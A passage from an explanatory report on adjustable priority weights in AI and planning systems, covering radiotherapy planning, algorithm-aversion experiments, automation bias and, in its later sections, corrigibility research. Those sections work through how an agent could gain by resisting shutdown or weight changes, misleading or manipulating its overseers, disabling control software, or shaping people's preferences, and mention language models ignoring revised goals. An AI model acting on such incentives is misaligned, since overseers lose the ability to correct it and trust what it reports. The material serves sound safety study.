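The blended dose on the screen may differ from the dose the machine can deliver. The machine shapes each beam with movable metal leaves, which can produce only certain patterns in a reasonable time. After the physician chooses a plan, a program has to convert it into leaf positions and recalculate the dose. The final balance between treating the tumour and sparing the bladder may therefore differ slightly from the one the physician chose.

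The software can reduce this gap by calculating the leaf positions before the person starts to navigate. The physicians in Müller's experiment used a research version that did this, while the original plans came from a commercial version that converted the plan afterwards. The physicians therefore had a slightly more accurate preview, which makes the lack of a clear preference for their plans more notable.

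A blend of many prepared plans can require many different leaf patterns. In *Deliverable navigation for multicriteria step and shoot IMRT treatment planning*, Craft and Richter show that a small number of plans is enough for each blend, fewer than theory requires in general. They propose preparing the leaf patterns for every stored plan and limiting how many plans a blend can combine. RaySearch, which makes the software Müller and colleagues used, claims on its own product page, *Multi-criteria optimization*, that the final dose now closely matches the preview for several kinds of treatment.

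Sliders may also leave out things that matter to the physician. Müller and colleagues point out that one slider cannot fully describe the dose to an organ. Moving it to remove a small area of excessive dose may change the dose elsewhere in the same organ. Standard objectives also don't account for differences in risk between patients who receive the same dose. Schubert, Teichert and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-level Multi-criteria Optimization for Risk-informed Radiotherapy*, propose adding each patient's biological risk factors to the planning process, so that physicians can explore trade-offs between dose and predicted harm. They developed the method using data from lung cancer patients. It could make the choice more relevant to the patient if the risk predictions are accurate.

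### Deciding beforehand and during a run

The physicians chose before treatment started and Forest's participants chose before take-off, so they could reject an option and return to an earlier one without consequences. A physician who spends 16 minutes on a brain tumour can consider one decision without interruption. Clare's operators made their choices while answering messages, identifying targets and approving launches, and they could not restore a destroyed target.

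The better blind ratings in some radiotherapy studies do not show that people would choose well during a run, because the planning studies do not test changes made partway through treatment. A prostate patient in Müller's study received radiation in 37 sessions, so a physician might want to change the balance after several weeks. The new plan would then have to account for the radiation already given.

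People may also find learned agents harder to adjust than the programs in these experiments. The planner in Clare's experiment calculated new schedules for the selected objectives, and radiotherapy software blends plans that it has already optimised. A conditioned policy may respond poorly to weights it has not trained on, as the container-port system did, so a manager could choose a weight that reflected their priorities and still get a worse schedule than necessary. Neither the port system nor the simulated truck was tested with the people who would use it.

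An experiment with learned agents would need to separate the value of human judgement from the value of changing the weights. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether their operators chose better weights than the designers or achieved something the planner could not have achieved alone. The orders specified the priorities for each five-minute period, so a program could have set the weights whenever a new order arrived. Comparing operators with such a program would show whether they contributed anything beyond passing on the orders.

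## How does being able to adjust a system affect people's trust in it?

In two of the planning experiments described above, people with more control felt more confident or trusted the plans more, but they did not score better. Whether the extra trust was good depends on how much trust the system deserved.

*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021) treats trust in automation as a person's willingness to rely on it. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) separates trust, an attitude, from *reliance*, the behaviour that follows from it. People rely too little when they reject correct advice and too much when they follow wrong advice. Their trust is *calibrated* when they rely on a system when it deserves it and use their own judgement otherwise. Sheng and colleagues note that in partly automated cars, drivers with little trust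 take over more often, while too much trust can lead to a fatal crash.

Researchers used to look mainly for ways to make people follow automated advice more often. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), this has changed, partly because imperfect advisers are now in wider use.

### The right to change a forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people are more willing to use a forecasting model if they can change its forecasts. They had previously found that people avoid such a model after seeing it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than a person's. They call this *algorithm aversion*.

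In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile that each of 20 real high-school students had reached on a maths test. They had nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 extra for accuracy. They knew that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, most of them chose between the model's forecasts and their own. The groups differed in how far they could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use them.

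A second study repeated the task online with 816 people and tighter limits. An earlier version of the paper by Dietvorst and colleagues also reports an online experiment in which 1,040 people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The last column of the table compares the accuracy of everyone in each group, including those who turned the model down, with that of the people who could not make changes.

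| Task | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Chose the model | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory | None | 32% | – |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% | Better |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% | Better |
| Test scores, online | None | 47% | – |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% | Better |
| | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% | Better |
| | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% | Better |
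| Airline passengers, online | None | 47% | – |
| | Up to 5 ranks on each | 75% | Slightly better (*p* = 0.097) |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 77% | No different |

Almost as many people chose the model when they could change its forecasts by at most 2 percentiles as when they could change them by up to 10, although a change of 2 can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5. Those who chose the model used only about half of the change they were allowed, averaging 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles under the online limits of 10, 5 and 2. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but not necessarily more of it. They did not test limits below 2 or above 10.

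In a further experiment, being able to make small changes made people more likely to choose forecasts from either a person or a model. The share who chose another person's forecasts rose from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the model's rose from 46% to 69%.

Accuracy improved because more people used a model that forecast better than they did. Their changes to its forecasts did not help. In a third study, with 818 people, the researchers assigned everyone a method for the first ten forecasts. People who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged made significantly smaller errors than those who could adjust them freely, and about the same size errors as those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles. For the next ten forecasts, people picked their own method. The average error was 17.9 percentiles for limited adjustment, 18.2 for the unchanged model, 20.3 for free adjustment and 24.5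 for people relying on themselves. Some of these differences may reflect who chose which method.

In the airline task, the people who could change ten forecasts by any amount were no more accurate than those who could change nothing. Although 77% of them chose the model, some made large changes, and those who turned it down made especially bad forecasts. Another group, who saw the model's forecast for every state and could use it as they liked, made significantly smaller errors than the people who could change nothing.

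People who could adjust the forecasts in the third study were also more satisfied with the process. Afterwards, 30% of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to adjust it. They may have come to trust the model more, but Dietvorst and colleagues point out another possible reason. The group that couldn't adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not seen how large their own errors would be.

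The earlier version of the paper made the stronger claim that people who could adjust the forecasts lost less satisfaction and confidence when they learned how large their errors were. This effect would be useful but also worrying, since learning of large errors should lower people's trust in a poor system. The later version drops the claim because participants gave these ratings after hearing about both their errors and two other methods, and either could have changed their answers.

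### Two replications

*Outcome control* gives people a say in how a system's predictions are used in a decision, while *process control* gives them a say in how the model is made. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) compared the two in a paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Their online experiments only partly confirmed the benefit of outcome control, and they reported difficulty reproducing the earlier work. Letting people choose the training algorithm reduced aversion, but letting them change the model's inputs did not. Offering both kinds of control worked no better than offering one.

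Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found a clearer effect. In their preregistered study, 280 people predicted how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. The model they could use was off by about 80 bikes on average. Some participants could use its predictions only without changes, others could change each one by up to 50 bikes, and a third group could use them freely. Of those who had to decide whether to use the model, 73.9% chose it when they could change its predictions and 51.1% when they could not (*p* = 0.003).

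Half of the participants also saw how the model worked. It adds up a separate effect for each of six factors, such as temperature, so six charts can describe it completely. Of the people who saw the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, a difference well within chance. Their average error was also slightly lower, at 109 bikes compared with 116, which could also be chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect this small would take 1,289 people, so their study does not rule out such an effect. They showed the charts only once and did not check whether anyone studied them.

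Average errors were 128 bikes for people who could change nothing, 110 for those with the 50-bike limit and 100 for those who used the model freely. Even the best group's average was worse than the model's usual error of 80. Sixty-eight people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues see this as a sign that some users can spot and correct a model's mistakes, although small random changes to its predictions would also sometimes beat it over 20 predictions.

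All these experiments concern forecasts, which eventually prove right or wrong. A dispatcher who sets a weight changes what the system aims for, and no later outcome shows whether the weight was correct. Setting weights is also closer to process control, for which Cheng and Chouldechova's results were mixed. Being able to set weights may therefore affect trust less than being able to change an answer, or affect it differently.

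### More reliance on the same system

Letting people adjust a system can lead them to use it more without making it any better. Suppose people who use a model are off by 18 points on average and people who rely on their own judgment are off by 25. If letting people adjust the model raises the share who use it from 47% to 70%, the average error across everyone falls from 21.7 points to 20.1. If the model's users were off by 32 points instead, the same change would raise the average error from 28.3 to 29.9.

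Dietvorst and colleagues used only one model in each task, and they think people might refuse to use a much worse one. Bohlen and colleagues also tested a single model. An experiment could show that control calibrates trust by varying the system's quality and finding that the right to adjust it raises reliance on good systems more than on bad ones. Bohlen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Sele and Chugunova which, according to its title, found that putting a human in the loop increases uptake of automated decisions but reduces their accuracy.

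One danger is the *illusion of control*, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over a result. This could explain why the 2-percentile limit was popular. But participants had to type out a sentence stating their limit, so they knew how little they could change and may instead have liked having some influence.

People who adjust a system's weights may not know how much influence they have. A dispatcher who raises the weight on delivery from 0.40 to 0.65 still gets schedule B, and may credit the new setting if the afternoon happens to go well. The language-model system Swiss-Knife is a more extreme case, because its overall score hardly varied with the weights. Users who attributed differences between its answers to their settings would feel in control even though the settings had little effect.

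Sheng and colleagues built a route planner for automated cars that chooses routes partly by predicting how the driver's trust will change along the way. In a driving simulator with 22 people, those who took its route generally answered a survey more positively than those on the ordinary route. The researchers assumed that the car would handle every incident safely, so more trust was justified. If a car sometimes failed, a planner designed only to build trust could keep drivers away from situations that would reveal the car's limits.

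### Following advice when several objectives conflict

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Some of the evidence above points to a mild form of it. In the first forecasting study, people who saw the model's forecast before making their own gave forecasts that were 8.2 percentiles away from it on average, compared with 18.7 for people who didn't see it. Staying close to the model's forecast prevented very large errors, but the same tendency would also draw people towards a bad forecast.

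Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025), in *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, studied advice on trade-offs. Ninety people, mostly engineering students, chose between two jet engine brackets at a time. In the first experiment, 33 had to balance low weight against strength. In the second, the other 57 also had to consider manufacturing time. A simulated model suggested one bracket in each of 30 pairs. When one bracket ranked higher, the suggestion was right 71% of the time. In the other pairs, the brackets ranked equally and the model picked one arbitrarily.

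| | Two objectives | Three objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the suggestion when one bracket ranked higher | 57% | 62% |
| Followed the suggestion when the brackets ranked equally | 78% | 44–45% |
| Chose the higher-ranked bracket | 76% | 75–76% |

The figures are medians across participants. Someone who accepted every good suggestion and rejected every bad one would have followed 71% of the suggestions in the first row. Participants followed fewer, mostly because they turned down good suggestions. With two objectives, they chose correctly in 83% of cases when the suggestion was wrong but in only 73% when it was right.

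When the brackets ranked equally, people with two objectives followed an arbitrary suggestion far more often than the 50% expected by chance, even though their own priorities should have decided the choice. The effect disappeared with three objectives, and many of those participants described ranking the objectives themselves. But the two experiments were run more than two years apart with different people and brackets, so the extra objective may not explain the difference.

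In the first experiment, participants' median estimate of how often the model had suggested the better design was 70%, very close to the true rate. Their trust was therefore about right on average, but they trusted the model too little when it had a good reason for its suggestion and too much when it had none. Half of the people in the second experiment also saw an example of a similar bracket that the model would have suggested. Nandy and colleagues found no evidence that this affected their decisions.

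Some of the apparent mistakes may have been reasonable choices. The researchers ranked the brackets in rounds by setting aside the Pareto-optimal ones, then repeating this with the rest. A design from an earlier round is not always better than one from a later round. For example, a fifth courier schedule that scored 2 on delivery and 8.5 on energy would fall into the second round because D beats it on both, while A would be in the first. Yet with a weight of 0.2 on delivery, the new schedule is worth 7.2 and A only 3.6. The researchers reduced this problem by pairing brackets from rounds at least four apart. Still, some participants put strength first because the part was for an aircraft, while the model treated the objectives as equal.

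Participants could not tell the model to do the same. If they could have raised the weight on strength, its advice might have matched their priorities, giving them a better reason to follow it. In that case, control would improve the advice as well as people's reliance on it. Nandy and colleagues did not test this.

### Who is responsible after a person sets the weights?

Trust, as Sheng and colleagues use the term, includes giving the machine responsibility for an action. A person who sets the weights takes back some of that responsibility, but how much is unclear. The forecasting experiments offer little guidance, because participants who were wrong lost only their own bonus and nobody else had reason to blame them.

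One way to divide responsibility is to ask what would have happened if the person had left the setting alone. Suppose the dispatcher lowers the weight on delivery from 0.70 to 0.65 and parcels arrive late. The change moved the couriers from schedule A to schedule B, which delivers fewer parcels on time, so the dispatcher's decision made a difference. If the dispatcher had instead lowered the weight from 0.65 to 0.40, the couriers would have followed schedule B either way. In that case, a log showing only the new weight and the late parcels would make the dispatcher look responsible for delays they did not affect.

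Other failures come from the way developers built the system. A manager at the container port might choose one of the unfamiliar weight settings that the network handled poorly. The manager would be responsible for the balance between crane time and driving, but the training would have caused the avoidable loss on both. A dispatcher also cannot set a weight on fairness between neighbourhoods if the company never made fairness an objective.

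Even when a person makes a deliberate choice, the interface may also be partly to blame. When three operators destroyed targets against orders, Clare and colleagues listed poor design and too little training among the possible causes. If companies hold users responsible for every result that follows a change, users may learn to leave the settings alone even when they ought to change them.

### What would help people trust a system the right amount?

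An interface can show the effect of a change before the user commits to it. In the courier example, it could mark which schedule each part of the slider selects, so the dispatcher would know in advance when moving the slider won't change the schedule. Bohlen and colleagues suggest explanations that let people change the inputs and watch the predictions respond, since showing people fixed charts a single time had little effect. A preview would let people do the same with weights, though its effect on trust would still need testing.

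The system could also indicate when it has no good reason to prefer one option. At a weight of 0.38 on delivery, schedule B scores 6.76 and D scores 6.72. Recommending B alone would invite the dispatcher to follow arbitrary advice, as Nandy and colleagues' participants did with equally ranked brackets. Showing both schedules with their scores would leave the choice to the dispatcher. An overall accuracy figure is not enough, because Nandy's participants had a good idea of the system's accuracy and still followed the arbitrary advice. A warning about weights that the system handles poorly would be more useful.

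People also need feedback on their own changes. A weekly report could compare the results under the dispatcher's settings with estimated results under the default settings. A dispatcher whose changes kept worsening both the delivery and energy scores would have a reason to make fewer of them. The comparison would have to use the dispatcher's priorities, since a lower delivery score isn't a mistake if they meant to save energy.

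Limiting the size of changes is a less certain remedy. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, it kept forecasts close to those of a good model, but they warn that it may do harm when people know something the model does not. They cite a study of supply-chain companies by Fildes and others (2009), in which experts' large adjustments to forecasts reduced errors but their small ones did not help. A tight limit would have blocked the adjustments that helped. A dispatcher who knows that a marathon will close the city centre needs to make a large change, and a system could allow it while prompting for the reason and showing the expected effect.

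## Does adjustability make an AI system easier to oversee?

Oversight is people's ability to notice and correct a system's errors. Adjustable weights help with one kind of error, a bad trade-off between objectives. A system can also go wrong because its designers measured the wrong things or because it doesn't follow instructions.

### The case for adjustable priorities

In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) point out that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed to keep AI beneficial all require decisions to take account of several factors that may conflict. A designer who combines these factors into a single reward has to settle the conflicts beforehand. In a 2024 overview, Vamplew and colleagues add that designers often make mistakes when they specify rewards. They argue that a separate objective for each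 aspect of good behaviour may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single score.

Separate scores also make problems easier to find. Suppose the couriers are on schedule A, with a weight of 0.8 on delivery, and the weighted total drops from 8.4 to 8.0. The delivery score could have fallen from 10 to 9.5, or the energy score from 2 to 0. A supervisor who sees only the total can't tell whether a few parcels are late or the vans are wasting power. Harland and colleagues argue more generally that combining the objectives in advance removes the visibility and flexibility that people need to correct a system.

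Once the supervisor has found a bad trade-off, new priority weights can correct it immediately. The simulated truck from the earlier section took about 30 hours to train, so retraining it after every complaint would leave it driving badly or out of use for more than a day each time.

Changing the weights is also a milder response than shutdown. If the dispatcher stops the vans at noon after a morning on A, the day ends with 5 points for delivery. If the dispatcher switches to B instead, the day ends with 9 for delivery and 4 for energy. A dispatcher whose only control is a stop button may put up with a poor trade-off because stopping would lose the afternoon's deliveries.

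A supervisor who can adjust a system may keep doing so when it should be stopped. Each extra control also gives supervisors another way to make a mistake, as happened when three operators in Clare's experiment destroyed targets against orders. The two 2024 papers argue that adjustability is beneficial but don't test whether it helps supervisors catch or correct more problems.

### Objectives that are missing or badly measured

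*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses the principal-agent model from economics, in which an agent acts for a principal. In this model, an AI system becomes misaligned when its objectives are mis-specified or when it and the people it acts for have different information. Adjusting the weights on its objectives corrects only one kind of mis-specification, a wrong balance between objectives that the designers included and measured properly.

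Suppose the courier company has no objective for fairness between neighbourhoods, and that schedules A, B, C and D would score 2, 3, 8 and 4 for fairness. A dispatcher who receives complaints from a neglected neighbourhood can move the weight on delivery anywhere from 0 to 1 but will only get A, B or D, the three least fair schedules. If the company made fairness a third objective, weights of 0.4 on delivery, 0.3 on energy and 0.3 on fairness would select C, which has a weighted score of 6.5 against 5.9 for B. The dispatcher can't add this objective in the middle of a shift, because somebody has to define the fairness score and, unless the company can calculate it from old records, the agent has to collect new experience and train again.

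Harland and colleagues suggest that an agent's record of its own adjustments might reveal that an objective is missing. For example, if a dispatcher has tried every schedule and is still displeased, the problem is probably something other than delivery or energy. The record is only a hint, and someone still has to work out what the missing objective is.

Vamplew and colleagues say that when a system serves many people, its objectives must include everything that any of them considers relevant. Most research on multi-objective reinforcement learning covers only two to four objectives, while a system based on Shalom Schwartz's well-known psychological theory of human values would need ten. There are 92,378 ways to divide the weights among ten objectives in steps of 0.1. A supervisor could inspect ten separate scores but could hardly explore the trade-offs between them.

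A badly measured objective can be worse than a missing one, because raising its weight may increase the harm. Suppose the drivers on schedule A save time by marking parcels as delivered before handing them over, so A's recorded delivery score is 10 but its true score is 6. The dispatcher is running B, hears that parcels are late and raises the weight on delivery from 0.5 to 0.8. The program switches to A. The dispatcher sees the recorded delivery score rise from 8 to 10, so the correction appears to have worked, but the true score has fallen from 8 to 6.

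The language models that Tsoi and Dönmez trained on GPT-4's ratings are a less clear-cut example. Someone adjusting a slider between helpfulness and honesty would have found no good setting, and would not have learned from the slider that repetitive answers caused much of the problem.

### Agents that do not follow the setting

Weights are useful for oversight only if they change what the system does. Swiss-Knife's overall score, for instance, barely changed when its weights did. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the goal in the system prompt partway through a task, some models kept pursuing the old one.

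The problem is more serious when an agent goes beyond what people have authorised it to do. A slider for speed, cost and caution is a poor remedy, since an agent that exceeds the limits people set may also disregard the weights they set. Such limits are also meant to be strict, and treating them as weights would let the agent break them for enough gain elsewhere.

Systems that read people's reactions have a related weakness. Harland and colleagues warn that problems may stay hidden when an agent reviews its own behaviour, as it does in their design.

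Simpler systems raise fewer of these concerns. If a separate program looks up the schedule for the new weights and sends it to the vans, the schedule cannot prevent the change. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) likewise notes that it is easy to program a simple agent to shut down at the press of a button. Difficulties begin when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, manipulating the people who might press it, or building other agents without a button.

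A *corrigible* agent cooperates when its creators try to correct it, by changing its goals or by turning it off. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more neutral safety target than a full account of human values, because it requires only that the system stay open to correction, shutdown or modification. Changing the weights is one such modification.

### What an agent gains by blocking or steering a change

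Soares and colleagues argue that an agent that maximises almost any goal has a reason to protect that goal, because keeping it usually leads to a better future, judged by that goal, than having it replaced. The courier schedules show how large this incentive can be, and that an agent that does not care about its present weights has a different incentive.

Suppose the dispatcher changes the weight on delivery at noon, when half the shift remains, and that following a schedule for half a shift earns half its full score. One agent values the afternoon using the weights it has before the change, while another uses whatever weights are in force that afternoon. The table shows how much each agent gains or loses from the change.

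| Weight on delivery | Afternoon schedule | Gain or loss by the old weights | Gain or loss by the weights in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.2 | D instead of A | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| 0.8 to 0.7 | A, as before | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | A instead of B | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| 0.5 to 0 | D instead of B | −0.5 | +1.0 |

At a weight of 0.8, half a shift on A is worth 4.2 points and half a shift on D is worth 2.1. An agent that judges schedules by its old weights loses 2.1 points when the dispatcher moves the weight to 0.2, so it would gain by preventing the change. It never gains from a change, because it is already running the best schedule for those weights.

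An agent that uses the weights in force has little to lose from that change but a lot to gain from others. Half a shift is worth 3.5 points at a weight of 0.5 and 5 points at a weight of 1, so the agent gains by nudging the dispatcher towards caring only about delivery. The best weight for such an agent is always at one end of the scale, because the score of the best available schedule, plotted against the weight, is a curve that bends only upwards. Which end is best depends on the units. If the company recorded energy in units half as large, half a shift at a weight of 0 would be worth 9 points, and the agent would gain most by pushing the dispatcher towards saving energy.

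Changing the weight can raise or lower this agent's score even when the couriers' behavior stays the same. For example, lowering the weight from 0.8 to 0.7 leaves them on A but reduces the agent's score by 0.4.

An agent acts on these incentives only if it can predict that the weights may change and can influence the change. An agent that only assigns parcels can do neither, but one that also writes the forecasts on the dispatcher's screen could make the slider's middle settings look worse than they are.

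### Two remedies that fall short

A designer might add another objective, such as "do not interfere with the weights", and penalise the agent for breaking it. A penalty of 1 point would not stop an agent that stands to lose 2.1. A penalty of 3 points would, but only for the kinds of interference the designer thought to include. Soares and colleagues consider this approach unsatisfactory because it leaves the original incentive in place, so the agent still benefits from influencing people in ways the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

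Another proposal is to make the agent uncertain about its own goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites the Off-Switch Game, a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and others. In this model, an agent that is trying to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what the person values accepts shutdown, because the person's decision to switch it off is useful evidence about those values. The result depends on the agent already pursuing the person's real interests, and building such an agent is an unsolved problem.

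Soares and colleagues object that an agent uncertain about what people want may still resist attempts to correct how it learns this. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to be able to complain if it does something alarming. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would still resist being turned off. It is uncertain about which drug works better, but the programmers' mistake was in how they defined the goal.

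### Utility indifference

A third approach tries to remove the incentive itself. In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagines an AI guarded by a person holding a detonator. The threat does not make the AI safe, because the AI could try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. He proposes making the AI indifferent to the detonation instead. In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), he adapts the idea to agents that change their goals as they learn what to value, and that could gain by manipulating this process.

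For the couriers, a designer could start with the agent that uses the weights in force and add a payment to its score whenever the dispatcher changes them:

payment = V(old weights) − V(new weights)

Here V is the best score the agent can expect from the rest of the shift with those weights. If the dispatcher moves the weight from 0.8 to 0.2, the agent receives 4.2 − 3.9 = 0.3 points. If the weight goes from 0.5 to 1, the agent receives 3.5 − 5 = −1.5 points. Either way, the agent has the same expected score as it would have had without the change, so it gains nothing by preventing or encouraging one. These points don't depend on which schedule the agent then runs, so it still picks the best schedule for the new weights.

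Soares and colleagues examine the simplest version of the problem, a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they press it, the agent earns a fixed payoff *c* for shutting down. The researchers prove that the agent benefits from interfering with the button if *c* is too low or too high.

Suppose the afternoon is worth 4.2 points if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. By spending 0.2 points on misleading the dispatcher, the agent can reduce this chance to 10%. Its expected scores are:

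Without interfering: 0.5 × 4.2 + 0.5*c*

With interfering: 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1*c*

Interfering is better for the agent whenever *c* is below 3.75. If the agent can instead spend 0.2 points to raise the chance of a press to 90%, it benefits from doing so whenever *c* is above 4.25. Soares and colleagues consider this second failure potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot press the button itself might deliberately cause harm to make people press it.

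A payoff of 4.2, the value of carrying on, removes both incentives to interfere. But the margin for error depends on how much the agent loses by interfering. If it can mislead people without losing anything, the two thresholds meet at 4.2, and any mistake in the estimate gives it a reason to interfere in one direction or the other.

### What indifference leaves out

Soares and colleagues want an agent's utility function to meet five conditions. It should make the agent:

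- shut down when somebody presses the button;
- have no incentive to prevent a press;
- have no incentive to cause one;
- build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

*Corrigibility* (2015) lists five conditions for an agent that accepts shutdown, but found no design that met them all. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), its designs fail the fourth condition, that any agents the system creates must also obey shutdown commands. A language-model agent that hands route planning to a second agent could fail in a similar way if it doesn't pass on a dispatcher's new priority weights.

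An indifferent agent also has no reason to help people oversee it. *Human Control* (2023) notes that it need not preserve equipment that matters only during a shutdown or make sure that it receives the correct instruction. Suppose such an agent could save 0.1 points by closing the software that connects the slider to the vans. The dispatcher could no longer change the weights, but the agent would lose nothing from this, so it would gain 0.1 points overall. If the dispatcher means to set the weight to 0.5 but types 0.05, the agent switches to D and has no incentive to ask whether this is a mistake.

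The size of the compensation is also easy to get wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) analyses a simple version in which the agent receives whatever it would have expected to earn from the moment it reached the button. An agent compensated this way may still avoid the button. Suppose vans receive new weights only when they pass the depot, and the detour reduces the agent's score by 0.2 points. Compensation at the depot covers the 4.0 points the agent could still earn from there, but it could have earned 4.2 by staying away.

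More recent designs address some of these gaps. *Human Control* describes *causal indifference*, which also removes the agent's incentive to influence the instruction but gives it reasons to be ready to follow a shutdown instruction and to avoid building agents that would not. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to convert any goal into one that accepts updates. The paper claims that this method meets every condition on the list except the fourth, which an extension addresses. It also lists further requirements from other researchers, such as keeping people informed enough to ask for a shutdown when that would be beneficial. A dispatcher needs similar information to know when to change the weights.

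### Learning as if nobody will intervene again

Agents that learn by trial and error can come to avoid correction without planning to. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. Carrying is the more important job, but it rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore averages at most 0.5 points a step, and the robot learns to stay indoors. People shut it down only to keep it dry, but doing so changed what it learned about its job.

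Orseau and Armstrong define an agent as *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not stop it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best without them. They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, not as part of its environment. Q-learning qualifies because it updates its estimates using the best next action, regardless of what a person forced the agent to do. Sarsa, a related method, does not, because it uses the action the agent actually took, so a forced action with a low score lowers the estimates for the situations that led to it. A simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

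Many of the conditioned policies described earlier share Q-learning's advantage. Abels and colleagues compute the training target as if the agent will keep the same weights from the next step onwards. An agent trained this way does not learn what it would lose if the weights changed, so it has no reason to prevent a change. This protection weakens if the agent can observe the weights as part of its surroundings, or if it is trained on its performance over whole runs during which the weights changed.

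The mathematical result assumes that the designers specified the reward correctly, so it does not help when an objective is missing or badly measured. The proof for Q-learning also requires a task in which the agent can get from any situation to any other, which excludes tasks with irreversible steps, such as releasing a reservoir's water.

The third restriction matters most for oversight. If people always interrupted the agent in certain situations, it might never learn what to do there. The theory therefore has the agent sometimes carry on after somebody presses the button, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. In one version that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, this probability is a constant, at most 1, divided by the natural logarithm of the number of steps. With the constant at 1, the agent ignores about 14% of interruptions after 1,000 steps and about 7% after a million.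 A smaller constant reduces these figures but slows learning.

An agent that assumes nobody will change its priorities also fails to prepare for a change. The couriers' agent might run the batteries down in the morning because it expects to stay on A all day, leaving too little charge if its priorities change in the afternoon. An agent that expected changes could keep more options open, but it would also have the information it needs to avoid those changes.

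### Influencing what people want

The remedies so far concern changes that people make for their own reasons, but an agent can also influence those reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this case. The model has a set of possible reward functions, each representing a state of mind the person could be in, and the agent's actions can move the person from one state to another.

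In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but at +100 once it has made him a believer. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, its total is −100 after the first step, zero after the second and positive from the third, so it turns him into a believer whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues point out that the ratings alone are not enough to tell whether this is wrong. A student who dislikes mathematics until a tutor has taught him enough to enjoy it might give the same ratings.

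They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count.

| Objective | Preferences used to score the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so it gives even more scope for influence |
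| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can hold the person to preferences they have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and some harmful influence remains |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | May allow little more than doing nothing |
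| Myopic reward | Those at each moment, without planning ahead | Still rewards quick influence, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | All the preferences the person could come to have, none of which may rate the result below doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option that passes |

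The agent that gains by nudging the dispatcher to an extreme is maximising real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained on clicks do much the same. They compare the usual training of language models on human feedback to maximising final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. On this view, training can reward a model for flattering people, falsely sounding authoritative and hiding information. Language models' tendency to agree with their users is consistent with this.

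Shortening an agent's planning horizon reduces some kinds of influence and makes others worse. Suppose the couriers' agent loses 2 points by talking the dispatcher into moving the weight from 0.5 to 1. The change gains it 1.5 points over half a shift and 3 over a full one, so persuading the dispatcher is worthwhile only if the agent plans for the full shift. Clickbait, by contrast, attracts attention now but makes people trust the recommendations less, so a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is safe in general.

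### Weights that the agent cannot influence

An agent gains nothing by trying to steer the weights that score it if its choices can't affect them. Many of the training methods described earlier meet this condition because a program draws the weights at random, whatever the agent does. The condition no longer holds if a company keeps training the agent on live shifts, where dispatchers choose weights partly in response to what the agent has shown them.

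Carroll and colleagues show that removing the link between a person's later preferences and the agent's score is not enough. Under "initial reward", the agent removes this link by using the person's first preferences throughout. In one of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant encourages him, and he becomes one but hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted that, although he now rates each further step at −10.

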